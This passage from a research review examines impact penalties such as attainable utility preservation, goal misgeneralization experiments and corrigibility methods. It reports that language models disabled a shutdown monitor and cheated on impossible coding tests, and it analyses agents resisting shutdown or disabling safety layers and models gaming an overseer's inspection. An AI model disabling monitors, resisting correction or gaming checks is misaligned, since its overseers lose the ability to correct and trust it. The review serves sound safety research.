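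Wainwright and Eckersley trained neural networks on randomly generated levels with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. They then tested the networks on 100 fixed levels of each type, with ten runs per level. Some agents received a simple impact penalty for every cell that differed from its starting state. In the table below, the first number in each entry is the share of the task completed and the second is the damage to green patterns, both as fractions of the maximum.

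| Task | No penalty | Weight 1.0 | Weight 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build, no spawners | 0.48 / 0.35 | 0.42 / 0.21 | 0.26 / 0.13 |
| Remove, no spawners | 0.76 / 0.27 | 0.70 / 0.19 | 0.49 / 0.12 |
| Build, with spawners | 0.48 / 0.27 | 0.29 / 0.23 | 0.03 / 0.07 |
| Remove, with spawners | 0.76 / 0.28 | 0.29 / 0.10 | 0.01 / 0.01 |

Without spawners, a penalty weight of 1.0 cut the damage by 30 to 40 percent. The agents completed somewhat less work and took much longer, with the removal task going from 69 steps to 153. With spawners, the tradeoff between damage and completed work was far worse, and at a weight of 1.5 the agents did little damage because they did almost nothing.

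The penalty also caused damage. The spawners keep changing the grid, and a penalty measured against the starting state gives the agent a reason to undo those changes. In the removal task with spawners, a penalty weight of only 0.5 raised the disruption of yellow patterns from 0.09 to 0.91. In a navigation task, where the agent only had to find the exit, the success rate fell from 64 percent of runs without a penalty to 6.7 percent with a weight of 0.1. The penalized agents did no less damage to the green patterns.

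### Attainable utility preservation in SafeLife

In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner and colleagues tested AUP on four SafeLife tasks. They generated sets of eight levels for each task, and trained and evaluated each agent on the same set. Most tasks had four sets, with up to five random seeds per set.

The AUP agent first moved at random for 100,000 steps, and the researchers used its observations to train the network that supplies the auxiliary reward. It spent the next million steps learning the Q-values for that reward. For the remaining 3.9 million steps, it trained on the penalized reward while the penalty weight rose from 0.001 to 0.1. The gradual rise matters because an agent that faces a heavy penalty before learning its task may stop acting. Turner and colleagues tuned these settings on one task, append-still-easy, and used them on all four.

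The table compares the AUP agent with a PPO agent that had no penalty.

| Task | What the agent does | Reward | Side effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| append-still-easy | Builds patterns, no spawners | higher | 27.8% |
| prune-still-easy | Removes red cells, no spawners | about equal | about 75% |
| append-still | Builds patterns among more green cells | lower | 63% |
| append-spawn | Builds patterns near spawners | 111% | 39% |

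The AUP agent achieved a better trade-off between reward and damage than Wainwright and Eckersley's agents did. In three of the four tasks, it earned about as much reward as the agent without a penalty, or more, and did less damage. On append-spawn it also finished in two-thirds of the time the unpenalized agent took. On append-still it was slower, taking about 780 steps per run compared with 472.

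On prune-still-easy, AUP removed only a quarter of the side effects, and the simple penalty for changed cells removed far more. The simple penalty also prevented more side effects than AUP on append-still. It earned less reward than AUP in both tasks, and Turner and colleagues note that counting changed cells comes close to computing the hidden score when nothing moves by itself. On append-spawn, where the grid changes constantly, the agent with the simple penalty wandered erratically and usually earned nothing. So the best evidence that AUP improves on the simple penalty comes from one of the four tasks.

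Turner and colleagues then varied the number of training levels on append-still-easy, trying 8, 16, 32 and an unlimited supply in which every run took place in a new level. With more levels, side effects tended to rise, and the default version of AUP earned less reward. Even the worst AUP version they tried did less damage than PPO at every number of levels. They suspect that the network behind the auxiliary reward, which compresses the whole view into one number, could not represent so many levels well. That would explain the falling reward, but an agent trained on eight levels may also have learned routes that happen to be safe in those eight.

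The size of the effect is uncertain even on this task. In these further runs, the default AUP agent's side effects were just over half of PPO's, compared with 27.8 percent in the main comparison. Turner and colleagues' data suggest that performance depended on which levels the generator produced. With a final penalty weight of 0.5, the agent became more cautious, and at higher weights it stopped moving.

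It is also unclear why AUP worked here. It did well with one auxiliary reward and worse with four or eight, although more auxiliary rewards had helped in the gridworlds. If AUP works by keeping many goals within reach, adding more should not hurt. Turner and colleagues suggest that the penalty may partly act as a shaping reward, an extra signal that makes the task easier to learn. The AUP agent did learn faster than PPO once its penalized training began. A version whose auxiliary reward came from random weights on a shrunken image cut side effects by 48 percent on append-spawn but only slightly elsewhere.

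### What the agents could have learned

The planners in the AUP gridworlds were built to pursue the penalized reward, and only the auxiliary Q-values were learned. This makes the planners useful for finding faults in the formula. When one of them put the vase back on the belt, the cause had to be the baseline rather than an accident of training. But because the planners never had to learn their goal, the experiments can't show what happens when an agent learns the wrong one.

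The table-learning agents learned their policies, but Turner and colleagues tested them in the same layout they had trained in. In a fixed layout, "reach the goal" and "go to this square" call for the same moves, as do "keep your options open" and "don't push this crate down". Moving the goal after training would not have distinguished these either, because a table has a separate entry for each state, and experience in one state doesn't change the entries for states the agent has never visited. In a rearranged room, the agent would have no useful estimates and would probably wander or get stuck. Goal misgeneralization requires an agent that stays competent in new situations, so these agents could not have shown it.

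The networks trained in SafeLife can carry what they learn over to new levels. They also had to learn from experience to respond to the penalty, because they had no planner to compute it. They did, which shows that training on a penalized reward can produce a more careful policy. This is modest evidence for the claim about learned goals, which would have failed if the networks had learned the task but ignored the penalty. But the main comparison used the eight training levels, where habits that fit only those levels would have scored as well as general caution.

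The runs with unlimited levels are more informative. Each used a level new to the agent, and the AUP agents still did less damage than PPO, so their caution did not come only from memorizing eight maps. Wainwright and Eckersley's 100 test levels provide a similar check for the simpler penalty. In both studies, though, the same kind of generator produced the training and test levels, so any coincidence in the training levels probably also appeared in the test levels.

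Colour is one such coincidence. The fragile patterns that count in SafeLife's hidden score are green, while the yellow patterns grow back. An agent that had learned to keep away from green cells would therefore score about as well as one that had learned to preserve attainable utility. Wainwright and Eckersley consider it cheating for designers to use a penalty that singles out green cells, but a network can still learn to rely on colour by itself. Telling the two agents apart would require a distinguishing level, where pursuing the proxy goal scores badly on the specified reward. A level with fragile yellow patterns might work, but neither SafeLife study reports such a test.

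The rise in side effects with more training levels doesn't show whether the agents had learned a wrong goal. It could occur if agents trained on eight levels had learned proxies that suited those levels, because more variety would remove the proxies and expose how hard the real task is. But a poor auxiliary reward would produce the same rise, and an agent that does more damage and also earns less reward may simply be less capable. The lava world did change between training and testing, but its agents had no impact penalty and lost their competence, so it doesn't test whether a penalty protects against a wrongly learned goal.

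These experiments therefore support the original claim for impact penalties. When the task reward left out a crate, a person or a green pattern, a penalty that wasn't defined in terms of them often protected them, at least in small worlds and against damage the researchers had arranged to measure. The support is strongest for planners and varies a good deal for trained networks. The results provide almost no evidence on the claim about wrongly learned goals, because an agent that had learned the penalized reward would have looked the same in almost every test as one that had learned a close proxy for it.

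The studies were not designed to test whether impact penalties protect against a wrongly learned goal. Lindner and colleagues explicitly limit their review to side effects that would remain even if an oracle supplied the optimal policy for the given reward. This excludes every case where training produces a different goal.

### Later work

Apart from DeepMind's partial repeat in gridworlds, there appears to be no published independent rerun of either AUP study. Turner reprinted both with small revisions in a 2022 dissertation. In the introduction, Turner imagines powerful agents optimizing learned reward functions that merely correlated with the task reward in training, so Turner was aware of the problem of wrongly learned goals. The reprinted experiments do not test for it, and Turner writes that the dissertation offers no reliable way to keep AI agents from seeking power.

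Other researchers have extended the work but not replicated it. *Safety Aware Reinforcement Learning (SARL)* (2020) applies another method for avoiding side effects to SafeLife, and *Be Considerate* (2021) studies an agent's effects on other agents. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* computes Q-values for imagined situations and penalizes only changes it counts as harmful.

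Impact measures have been slow to scale up. *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations* (2025) describes them as limited to relatively simple environments such as gridworlds, because they need to observe the state of the world. SafeLife is a partial exception, since its agents saw only a window of 25 by 25 cells, but it is still a grid with fixed rules and a built-in no-op.

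Recent work with more capable agents has changed the method. *RLVP* (2026) adds a training penalty for specific actions that a program can check. This cut destructive actions to a sixth of their level under training on outcomes alone, and the agent also issued more productive commands. The result is strong evidence for penalties in training, but designers must name the forbidden actions, a task impact penalties were meant to spare them. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) adapts AUP's penalty to language-model agents. It applies the penalty during use, to actions the agent has already proposed, instead of adding it to the training reward.

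## Where the penalty acts: training reward, planner or check on the model

In SafeLife, Turner and colleagues put the penalty into the reward that trained the agent. In their gridworlds, most agents were planners that subtracted the penalty each time they chose an action. If the learned goal is wrong, a trained network may lose the caution it learned in training, while a planner still subtracts the penalty for damage on its way to the wrong place. Designers could also limit training to models with a built-in penalty, or inspect a model before they use it.

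### A penalty in the training reward

Turner stated the most ambitious hope for impact measures in *Reframing Impact*, a series of essays that began in 2019. The hope was that an impact measure might be the first safeguard to stop a powerful agent with an imperfect objective from causing a disaster, without requiring designers to assume anything about that objective. Turner argued that a safeguard is pointless if it fails whenever the main plan fails. Value learning, in which an AI infers what people want, protects people only if the inference succeeds. An agent that accepts correction may still act too quickly for anyone to correct it. Turner wrote that once designers had the mathematics for an impact measure, they could write the code without first solving another hard problem.

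An "imperfect objective" could be a wrong specified reward or a wrong learned goal. Evan Hubinger, first author of *Risks from Learned Optimization*, took Turner to mean learned goals as well, and objected in October 2019. Designers normally add an impact measure to the loss function, which training minimizes (in reinforcement learning, the loss is roughly the negative of the reward). If the problem is that the model does not pursue what the loss describes, adding another term to the loss does little to help.

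The training scores show why. Let T be the task reward that a policy collects in training and P the total penalty it incurs. Ignoring discounting, two policies differ in score by

(T₁ − T₂) − λ · (P₁ − P₂)

In the earlier example where every vase stood on a red rug, suppose policy 1 preserves attainable utility and policy 2 only keeps off red rugs. If they take the same routes, both brackets are zero, and the scores are equal whether λ is 0.67 or 67. Raising λ increases the penalty for damage, but it can't distinguish two policies that do the same damage in training.

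Koen Holtman's *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) aims to make an agent corrigible, meaning that it lets people correct it or shut it down. The method adds a correction term to the agent's utility function so that the agent is indifferent to whether people press its shutdown button. In a 2019 discussion of the paper, Hubinger considered this broadly similar to attainable utility preservation (AUP) and relative reachability, and named three difficulties they share. The penalty must not miss anything, designers must balance it against performance, and a model trained on it must learn to always behave accordingly. Hubinger considered the last the hardest. The gridworld experiments mostly addressed the first two.

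Hubinger allowed for an exception in a footnote to his October objection. Training finds some models more easily than others, and adding a term to the loss can change which is easiest. A penalized reward might therefore lead training to a model that avoids damage in general, even though a rug-avoiding model would have scored just as well. Hubinger was sceptical of relying on this because it seems hard ever to know whether it will work. Holtman was more hopeful and expected an agent scored on corrigible behaviour would probably turn out more corrigible. The SafeLife results in new levels somewhat support Holtman's view, but those levels were too similar to the training levels to resolve Hubinger's doubt.

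### Limiting impact during training

In 2019, Matthew Barnett distinguished four uses for impact measures, only one of which is aimed mainly at wrongly learned goals. Another is as a regularizer, a term that keeps a model from drawing strong conclusions from little evidence. Barnett imagines an AI that starts with laundry and dishes while it learns what people want, and takes on something like running a company once it has learned enough for the penalty to be phased out. An impact measure could also limit the influence of a system with a narrow job, such as answering questions. Finally, research on impact could help people think clearly about AI even if nobody ever used a penalty.

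The remaining use for an impact penalty is as a safety protocol during training and testing. Barnett was most worried that a search over many possible models would find one that optimizes for something its designers never intended. Such a model starts out unaligned and improves only gradually. As experiments grow, agents may also need to know more about the real world during training, which makes their mistakes more dangerous. An impact limit would reduce the harm until the designers had finished testing, and the final system would not need one.

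This is a good reason to limit impact in training, but a penalty in the reward is a poor way to do it. An agent has to learn to respond to its reward, so the penalty has the least effect at the start, when Barnett expects the agent to be furthest from its intended goal. In SafeLife, Turner and colleagues also kept the penalty weight very low at first. A limit that protects people from an untrained agent has to work even if the agent has learned nothing, for example by blocking some of its actions.

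Turner later became less optimistic about the ambitious hope. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Turner said that the approach "doesn't engage with issues like inner alignment". Turner also expected competition to undermine the approach. If firms could adjust the limit on a powerful AI's impact, each would be under pressure to raise it a little further, and a single firm that went too far could cause a disaster.

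Turner has since rejected the idea that a reward function specifies an agent's goal, and has added a warning about this to an earlier essay on impact measures. Turner now argues that in many cases a reward signal works like a learning rate for a single piece of data, determining how strongly training reinforces the computations that produced an action. If this is right, a trained network need not weigh the penalty against its task. The penalty makes training weaken the computations that led to damage, which may or may not make the network cautious in general. The earlier calculation for the crate describes a planner, but may not describe a trained network.

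A penalty in the training reward can therefore protect against a wrongly learned goal only if caution carries over to new situations when the rest of the goal does not. This is more likely if training includes many situations in which careless policies incur a larger penalty than careful ones.

### A penalty in the decision rule

Suppose instead that the designers write the decision rule themselves. The robot's program lists the possible routes, values each one, subtracts the penalty and picks the route with the highest score. Only the estimate of which places are worth reaching comes from training. If the robot has wrongly learned to value the far corner, and the crate blocks the way there, the scores are the same as in the crate example, with the corner in place of the target. The detour still scores higher than the push, 0.577 to 0.461. The robot goes to the wrong place but does not wedge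 the crate on the way, which is the kind of protection Turner hoped for.

The protection depends on how highly the robot values the corner. If training had led it to value the corner at 10 instead of 1, the push would be worth 7.29 − 0.27 = 7.02 and the detour 5.90 − 0.01 = 5.89, so the robot would push the crate. The penalty no longer prevents the push once the learned value exceeds about 1.8. Designers therefore need an upper limit on how highly the agent can value an outcome, and a penalty weight large enough for that limit.

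The penalty also has learned parts. Even the planners that Turner and colleagues built used learned auxiliary Q-values. The convergence proof for AUP shows that if each Q-value is wrong by at most e, the penalty for n auxiliary rewards is wrong by at most 2ne. In the crate example, errors of 0.5 can reverse the decision. Each entry below gives the true value and then a possible estimate.

| | No-op | Push the crate | Take the detour |
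|---|---|---|---|
| Attainable utility, goal 1 | 4 / 3.5 | 1 / 1.5 | 3.9 / 4.4 |
| Attainable utility, goal 2 | 6 / 5.5 | 5 / 5.5 | 5.9 / 6.4 |
| Penalty | 0 / 0 | 4 / 2 | 0.2 / 1.8 |

With these estimates, Scale is 9, and at λ = 0.67 the penalty subtracted is 0.149 for the push and 0.134 for the detour. The push then scores 0.580 and the detour 0.456, so the robot wedges the crate even though its decision rule is correct and the penalty weight is unchanged.

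According to the proof, such errors eventually vanish if the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often. Nobody would want an agent to learn about irreversible damage that way outside a simulation. In a large world, a network has to estimate Q-values for situations that never came up in training, and those estimates can be wrong, just as a learned goal can. If everything valuable in training stood on a red rug, the network might predict a loss of attainable utility from stepping on red rugs and none from breaking a vase on bare floor. The planner would then subtract the wrong penalty every time. So a penalty in the decision rule still works when the task goal is wrong, but only if the penalty's learned parts are accurate in the same unfamiliar situation.

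### Separate utilities with fixed priorities

In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi (2025) addresses the problem of scale by limiting the task's value and ranking the task last. The agent maximizes a weighted sum of five utility functions, called heads, with weights α₁ to α₅. In order of priority, the heads cover waiting for human approval, keeping the off-switch usable, telling the truth, avoiding impact and doing the task.

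The impact head extends AUP to agents that cannot see the whole state of the world. It uses auxiliary functions that give each state a number between 0 and 1. For each function, it compares the expected value after the agent's action with the expected value after inaction, according to the agent's beliefs, and then averages the absolute differences. Ordinary AUP compares how well the agent could pursue each auxiliary goal from then on. Nayebi's impact head makes this comparison only if the designers choose functions that measure what is still possible, for instance whether someone can still switch the agent off. The 2025 version also treats inaction as leaving the world unchanged, so the agent would be penalized for changes that happen by themselves. In a workshop version published in 2026, Nayebi switches to the stepwise inaction baseline, which allows the world to change while the agent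 does nothing.

The weights are far enough apart that no gain on the task can justify a violation higher up. Task utility lies between −B and B, so it can make a difference of at most 2B. If c is the smallest impact that the agent must take seriously, the impact weight has to satisfy

α₄ > (2B / c) · α₅

With B = 1, avoiding impact must have more than 20 times the weight of the task when c = 0.1, and more than 2,000 times when c = 0.001.

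Nayebi's main theorem concerns a one-round game in which an assistant can act immediately, wait for a human to approve or switch it off, or switch itself off. Every optimal policy waits for the human, leaves the switch working, tells the truth, minimizes impact, and does the task as well as those priorities allow. The proof assumes that the assistant's actual goal is to maximize the weighted sum, which training on that sum does not guarantee.

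Nayebi also allows for errors. Let ε_model be the largest difference between the learned utility and the intended one, and ε_ctrl the amount by which the assistant's policy falls short of the best policy, measured by the intended utility. The probability of a violation in one round is then at most

C · (ε_ctrl + 4 · ε_model)

where C gets smaller as the weights move further apart. For example, weights of 100, 75, 50, 40 and 1, with B = 1 and c = 0.1, give a C of about 0.53. To guarantee fewer than one violation in a hundred rounds, ε_model could be no more than about 0.005 even if ε_ctrl were zero. That is a very small error in a sum where waiting for approval alone has a weight of 100.

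The abstract describes the learning error as a mean-squared error, which is an average, but the theorem limits the largest error in any possible history. This difference matters for wrongly learned goals because a utility function learned in rooms with red rugs can have a tiny average error there and a huge error on bare floor. An assistant that pursues some other goal will also usually fall far short of the best policy under the intended utility, which makes ε_ctrl large. The bound then rises above 1, and the theorem no longer rules anything out.

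The theorem for many rounds is even harder to apply. It requires each priority's safety margin to exceed 2W · γ/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor and W is the sum of the five weights, with the task's weight multiplied by B. The impact head's margin is always smaller than α₄, while W is more than four times α₄ because three of the other weights are larger than α₄. The condition therefore requires 8γ/(1 − γ) to be less than 1, so γ must be below one ninth. Such an agent would give almost no weight to anything beyond its next step or two, whereas the AUP gridworlds used a discount factor of 0.996.

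In the 2025 version, Nayebi concludes that the remaining challenge is the standard machine-learning problem of estimating the heads accurately. For the impact head, Nayebi suggests measuring distances between a language model's internal states. In the more cautious 2026 version, Nayebi writes that the results are not a turn-key solution for current language models. Nayebi also suggests hard-wiring the heads and the rule that combines them. If designers do this, a wrong task utility can do only limited harm because the other heads outrank it. If the agent learns the heads instead, estimating them accurately in unfamiliar situations is the same problem as learning the right goal.

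### A goal that accepts correction

*Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2026) aims instead to let designers replace a wrong goal once they notice it. The method turns almost any goal into a version that accepts such updates. In Hudson's example, every route to the agent's target crosses a tile that may send a shutdown signal, and a button off to one side disables the signal. Suppose the direct route takes four moves, the route past the button takes six, γ = 0.9, and the tile sends the signal 90 percent of the time.

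| Choice | Value under the original goal | Value under the transformed goal |
|---|---|---|
| Direct route, refuse shutdown | 0.729 | 0.729 |
| Direct route, accept shutdown | 0.073 | 0.779 |
| Button first, refuse shutdown | 0.590 | 0.590 |
| Button first, accept shutdown | 0.590 | 0.640 |

Under the original goal, the agent refuses to shut down, and would press the button if it couldn't refuse. Hudson gives the agent a way to refuse without losing anything, so it has no reason to use moves on the button. The transformed goal rewards the agent as if it had refused, whether or not it did, and adds a small bonus for accepting (0.05 in the table). The agent receives this reward when it chooses an action, before the action takes effect. Its discount factor is zero, so it ignores later rewards. Its best choice is now to take the direct route and accept shutdown.

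Hudson proves that optimal policies for the transformed goal accept updates, and that they do as well as the original goal's optimal policies until an update request arrives. The proof requires that the original goal place no value on what the agent's own goal is, and that two agents with different goals get the same results when they take the same action. Most importantly, it assumes that the agent's real goal is the transformed one, including the discount factor of zero. If training produced an agent whose goal was to be in the far corner for as long as possible, the theorem would not apply, and the agent might have a reason to refuse updates.

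Another of Hudson's theorems covers one narrow kind of misgeneralization. The learned goal must still have a discount factor of zero, and it may differ from the transformed goal only in situations where the agent's goal has changed, which training never included. For example, an agent that values the reward signal itself might want to rewrite its own goal to get more reward. Hudson proves that such an agent gains nothing by doing so, because it receives its reward before the rewrite could take effect. The theorem doesn't cover a goal that differs from the intended one in ordinary situations, such as a preference for corners.

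Hudson tested the idea on neural networks in a gridworld with two shutdown tiles, one of them meant for the designers' use. After training with the transformed goal, about 90 percent of 64 networks accepted a shutdown from that tile, which is close to the maximum because the tile sent its signal only 90 percent of the time. Under the other four training methods, fewer than 10 percent accepted it. Hudson tested the networks in the layouts they had trained in, so the result shows that training can produce the behaviour, but not that it survives in new situations.

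Hudson also described the transformed goal to three language models in a prompt. The models had to write code that passed impossible tests, under a monitor that could shut them down for cheating. With the goal in the prompt, they disabled the monitor in 1 percent of attempts, down from 73 percent, but still cheated about 92 percent of the time. A prompt tells a model which goal to pursue, so this experiment also doesn't test what training would have taught it. It does show that an agent can accept correction without behaving any better beforehand. Hudson notes that an agent may do significant damage before anyone asks it to stop, and points to AUP as one way to make agents more conservative in the meantime.

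### A safety layer on a finished agent

In the discussion with Hubinger, Holtman accepted that training may not faithfully reproduce a property of the training objective in the agent. Holtman would therefore rather train the agent first and then apply the corrigibility layer directly to it by transforming its software. Such a layer would not depend on what the agent had learned about correction during training.

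Hubinger had three objections. The trained model may be too opaque for anyone to see where the layer should go. The model could act dangerously during training, before it has the layer. It might also work out how to disable the layer afterwards. Holtman replied that the transformation also gives the agent an incentive to preserve the layer, so even an agent that knows how to disable it has no reason to. Holtman had in mind a training process that tests candidates in a virtual environment, and agreed that training in a real one would need additional safety measures.

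Holtman's answer about disabling the layer works for an agent with a utility function that designers can rewrite. Holtman said it was unclear whether anyone could transform a neural network or a table-driven agent in this way, but thought it might be easier with agents that search through options and score them numerically. A mesa-optimizer, usually the more worrying kind of model, could therefore be easier to fit with a penalty than one that follows learned rules without searching, although someone would first have to find the search process inside the network.

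### Restricting what training can find

Barnett suggested avoiding that difficulty by restricting the models that training can produce. Designers would write an explicit optimizer at the core of each model, and training would adjust only the parameters around it. The parameters would have to be limited enough that people could see what the model is optimizing for, but flexible enough to produce a useful model. Designers could then add an impact penalty to the optimizer's objective. Barnett found it difficult to imagine exactly how to do this.

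The robot's fixed part could be a program that searches for routes and subtracts the penalty, and its learned part could be a map that gives each square a value. Training might still produce a map that favours the corner, but the designers could see the mistake by inspecting it. Training could not remove the penalty, because it adjusts only the map.

Training could still cancel the penalty's effect if the designers train the map on task reward alone. A robot that pushes the crate earns 0.729, while one that takes the detour earns 0.590, so training favours maps that value the target at more than 1.8, the point at which the fixed penalty no longer outweighs the shortcut. To prevent this, designers can cap the values in the map or include the penalty in the training reward. They also have to make sure that a large learned component does not contain its own optimizer, because that optimizer's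 objective would have no penalty. A network that values real-world situations might have plenty of room for such an optimizer, although a map of a small room has little.

### Inspecting the model's algorithm

In the October objection, Hubinger also described how impact measures could help with inner misalignment. Designers would train a model to convince an overseer that its internal algorithm meets some impact criterion, instead of rewarding the model for low-impact behaviour. The overseer would check how the model works as well as what it does. Hubinger was sceptical of this too, and thought it more promising to work out what corrigibility looks like inside a model.

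Hubinger was more interested in a related measure called value-neutrality. If an overseer can divide a model into an objective and a procedure for optimizing it, the overseer can check separately whether the objective is acceptable and whether the procedure works equally well for different objectives. An AI that is good only at pursuing easily measured goals could gradually shift the world toward them, even if nobody gave it a bad objective.

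Let Y be a set of goals, f(y) the policy that the procedure produces for goal y, and V_y the discounted reward that a policy can expect under that goal. Hubinger's measure is a standard deviation:

neutrality(f, Y) = stdev of V_y(f(y)) − V_y(no-op), over all y in Y

In similar notation, with C as a scaling constant, the AUP penalty is

impact(s, a, Y) = (1/C) · Σ |Q_y(s, a) − Q_y(s, ∅)|

AUP adds up a single action's effects on the agent's ability to pursue every goal. The neutrality measure instead runs the procedure separately for each goal and compares the gains. A low value means that the gains are similar, however large they are.

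This example compares three procedures for planning housework against three possible goals. The invented numbers measure how much better each procedure satisfies each goal than if the robot did nothing.

| Procedure | Clean floors | Healthy plants | Company for the owner | Mean absolute change | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +4 | +4 | +4 | 4 | 0 |
| B | +9 | +3 | 0 | 4 | 3.7 |
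| C | +4 | −4 | +4 | 4 | 3.8 |

An average of absolute changes, as in AUP, gives all three procedures the same score, while the standard deviation identifies A as neutral. The measure has to keep the minus signs, because without them C would have a standard deviation of 0 even though it has a negative effect on one of the goals. Hubinger's formula originally took absolute values, but he removed them after Turner pointed out the mistake.

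A model can score perfectly for neutrality and still have the wrong goal. Procedure A would pursue a wrongly learned goal as effectively as the intended one, so the protection has to come from the check on the objective. That check requires a model that divides cleanly into two parts, and at least one researcher who discussed the proposal with Hubinger did not expect such a division to be possible. The reflex robot doesn't divide that way because it stores no objective.

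The measure also has practical problems. Hubinger acknowledged that V_y covers everything a policy would do in use, in situations nobody can sample in advance, and that Y would have to include all the values people care about. Impossible goals also distort the result. If a procedure adds 6 to each of two achievable goals and 0 to a third, the number of perpetual motion machines, the standard deviation is 2.8, even though the procedure favours neither achievable goal. A commenter who raised this problem thought some form of normalization might correct it but did not know which. A model that has information about the check might also act in ways that pass it without being neutral.

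If nobody can read an AI's objective, an overseer has to infer it from behaviour. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) considers an AI that has adopted a proxy for the utility its designers observe. The AI's actual utility function is hidden, so an observer can't calculate how far the two differ. With assumptions about how closely they are related, an observer could in principle still put limits on what the AI will do in new situations, though wider ones than if the AI's utility were known. Such assumptions are hard to justify for a proxy goal, because a close match in training is weak evidence of a close match in other situations.

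Overman and Bayati apply an AUP-like penalty from outside the agent. The penalty can restrain a wrongly learned goal without anyone identifying the goal, as long as the overseers that supply the penalty recognize harmful actions.

### What each placement needs

The table compares what would happen if a robot had wrongly learned to head for the corner and a vase stood in its way.

| Placement | Is the vase safe? | What has to be right |
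|---|---|---|
| Training reward | Only if the robot also learned to spare vases in rooms like this one | Varied training situations, auxiliary Q-values that are accurate in training, and caution that carries over to new rooms |
| Decision rule | Yes, if the penalty outweighs the shortcut to the corner | A limit on task values, and predictions and auxiliary Q-values that are accurate in the new room |
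| Restricted search | Yes, on the same conditions as for the decision rule | Also, no hidden optimizer in the learned part and no way for training to cancel the penalty |
| Inspection | Yes, if the designers find the wrong goal and don't use the robot | An objective that people can locate and read, and a model that can't mislead the inspector |
| Outside the agent | Yes, if the overseers object to the route | Overseers that recognize the damage in advance, and no way for the robot to act without them |

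In theory, the penalty is strongest in the decision rule, because there it does not depend on the agent having learned to care about it. But the AUP gridworld experiments did not test it against a wrongly learned goal, since their planners did not have to learn their task goal. Whether the penalty would restrain a planner that had learned the wrong goal depends on how highly the planner values that goal and on auxiliary Q-values learned from the same limited experience.

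## When the agent learns another goal, or only part of the penalty

Suppose the designers add an impact penalty to the training reward, and the robot gets excellent scores. In its training rooms, the target happened to always be in the far corner, and every vase stood on a red rug. The robot's task goal could be to reach the target or to go to the corner. From the penalty, it may have learned to preserve attainable utility everywhere, or only to keep off red rugs. All four combinations produce the same routes in training. The designers then move the target to the middle of the floor and put a vase on bare boards, where it blocks the shortest routes to both the target and the corner.

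| Task goal learned | Caution learned | In the new room | Protection that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach the target | General | Walks round the vase to the target | Everything the penalty formula covers |
| Go to the corner | General | Walks round the vase to the corner | Little damage, but the task stays undone |
| Reach the target | Keep off red rugs | Breaks the vase and reaches the target | Only for vases on red rugs |
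| Go to the corner | Keep off red rugs | Breaks the vase and stops in the corner | Only for vases on red rugs, and the task stays undone |

A penalty protects against a wrongly learned goal only if training produces the robot that heads for the corner and still walks round the vase. That robot wastes its time but breaks little. Amodei and colleagues suggested something similar, which was to learn an impact regularizer across many tasks so that the avoidance of side effects would carry over to new ones. But learned caution competes with whatever else the network has learned, so a strong enough pull toward the corner could still outweigh the robot's caution about the vase, as a high learned value outweighed the penalty for the planner.

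The robot that reaches the target and breaks the vase is easy to overlook because it would pass a test that scores only the task. But the penalty is part of the specified reward, so this robot is misaligned too. It may also make needless detours around empty rugs. Real networks can fall between these cases. For example, one might be careful around vases on any rug. A robot that had learned to do whatever it expects to score well would have taken the same routes in training as the other four.

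In *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, Turner and colleagues concede that people can write down a low-impact motivation without knowing how to train it into an AI. They think most of the work toward low-impact superintelligent AI begins with a better understanding of how AI generalizes. Existing evidence on this is mostly about task goals, with much less about caution.

### How rare the telling levels can be

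Early experiments showed that networks sometimes learn the wrong task goal. Besides the corner-seeking maze network, Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained networks to fetch a yellow diamond, then gave them a choice between a red diamond and a yellow line. The networks tended to choose the line, although the researchers had intended them to seek the shape. Shah, Varma and colleagues collected further cases. In CoinRun, a platform game, Langosco and colleagues found that the failure disappeared when pursuing the proxy goal led the agent away from the intended one in 2 percent of the training levels, but they did not test smaller percentages.

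Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, varied that share from 1 in 10 down to 1 in 100,000. They also proved when a wrong goal can survive training. Their proofs use regret, the amount by which a policy falls short of the best return available in a level:

regret(π, θ) = best return in θ − return of π in θ

where π is the policy, θ is the level, and the specified reward determines both returns. A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the specified reward. It is C-distinguishing if at least one policy that is optimal for the proxy has a regret of more than C. "At least one" matters because a level may expose some corner-seeking policies and not others. If two equally short routes lead to the corner and only one passes the cheese, a corner-seeking mouse might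 collect the cheese by luck.

Let α be the share of C-distinguishing levels in training and β the larger share in use, with all other levels non-distinguishing. Training never finds the exact optimum, so suppose it stops at a policy whose average return is within ε of the best. If α is at most ε and returns lie between 0 and 1, some policy meets this standard but pursues the proxy perfectly in use, where its average regret exceeds β · C.

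The proof constructs such a policy. In every non-distinguishing level, the policy pursues the proxy optimally, which is also optimal for the specified reward, so it loses nothing. In the distinguishing levels, it pursues the proxy at the expense of the specified reward and loses at most 1. Its average regret in training is therefore at most

(1 − α) · 0 + α · 1 = α ≤ ε

Once the agent is deployed, the distinguishing levels are common. If they make up 90 percent of levels and the policy loses more than 0.5 in each by pursuing the proxy, it loses more than 0.45 on average across all levels.

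Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested this in three 13-by-13 mazes with randomly placed walls. They trained neural networks with PPO, the algorithm used in SafeLife, for 200 million steps (400 million in the maze with keys). They always trained on the specified reward and used the proxy only to examine the trained agents. Under ordinary training, which draws levels from a fixed mix, the networks needed a surprisingly large share of distinguishing levels.

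| Maze | Rewarded | Proxy goal | Usual training level | Distinguishing level | Share needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | Reaching the cheese | Reaching the top left corner | Cheese in the corner | Cheese elsewhere | About 10% |
| Cheese on a dish | Reaching the cheese | Reaching the dish | Cheese on the dish | Cheese and dish apart | About 1% |
| Keys and chests | Opening chests | Collecting keys | 3 keys, 10 chests | 10 keys, 3 chests | About 10% |

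Each chest takes one key to open, so when keys are scarce, an agent that values keys for their own sake behaves much like one that values chests. When keys are plentiful, it makes long detours to collect keys it can't use. The agents that failed did well in the usual levels. In levels that distinguish the intended goal from the learned one, they still reached the corner or the dish, or carried surplus keys, so they were not merely confused.

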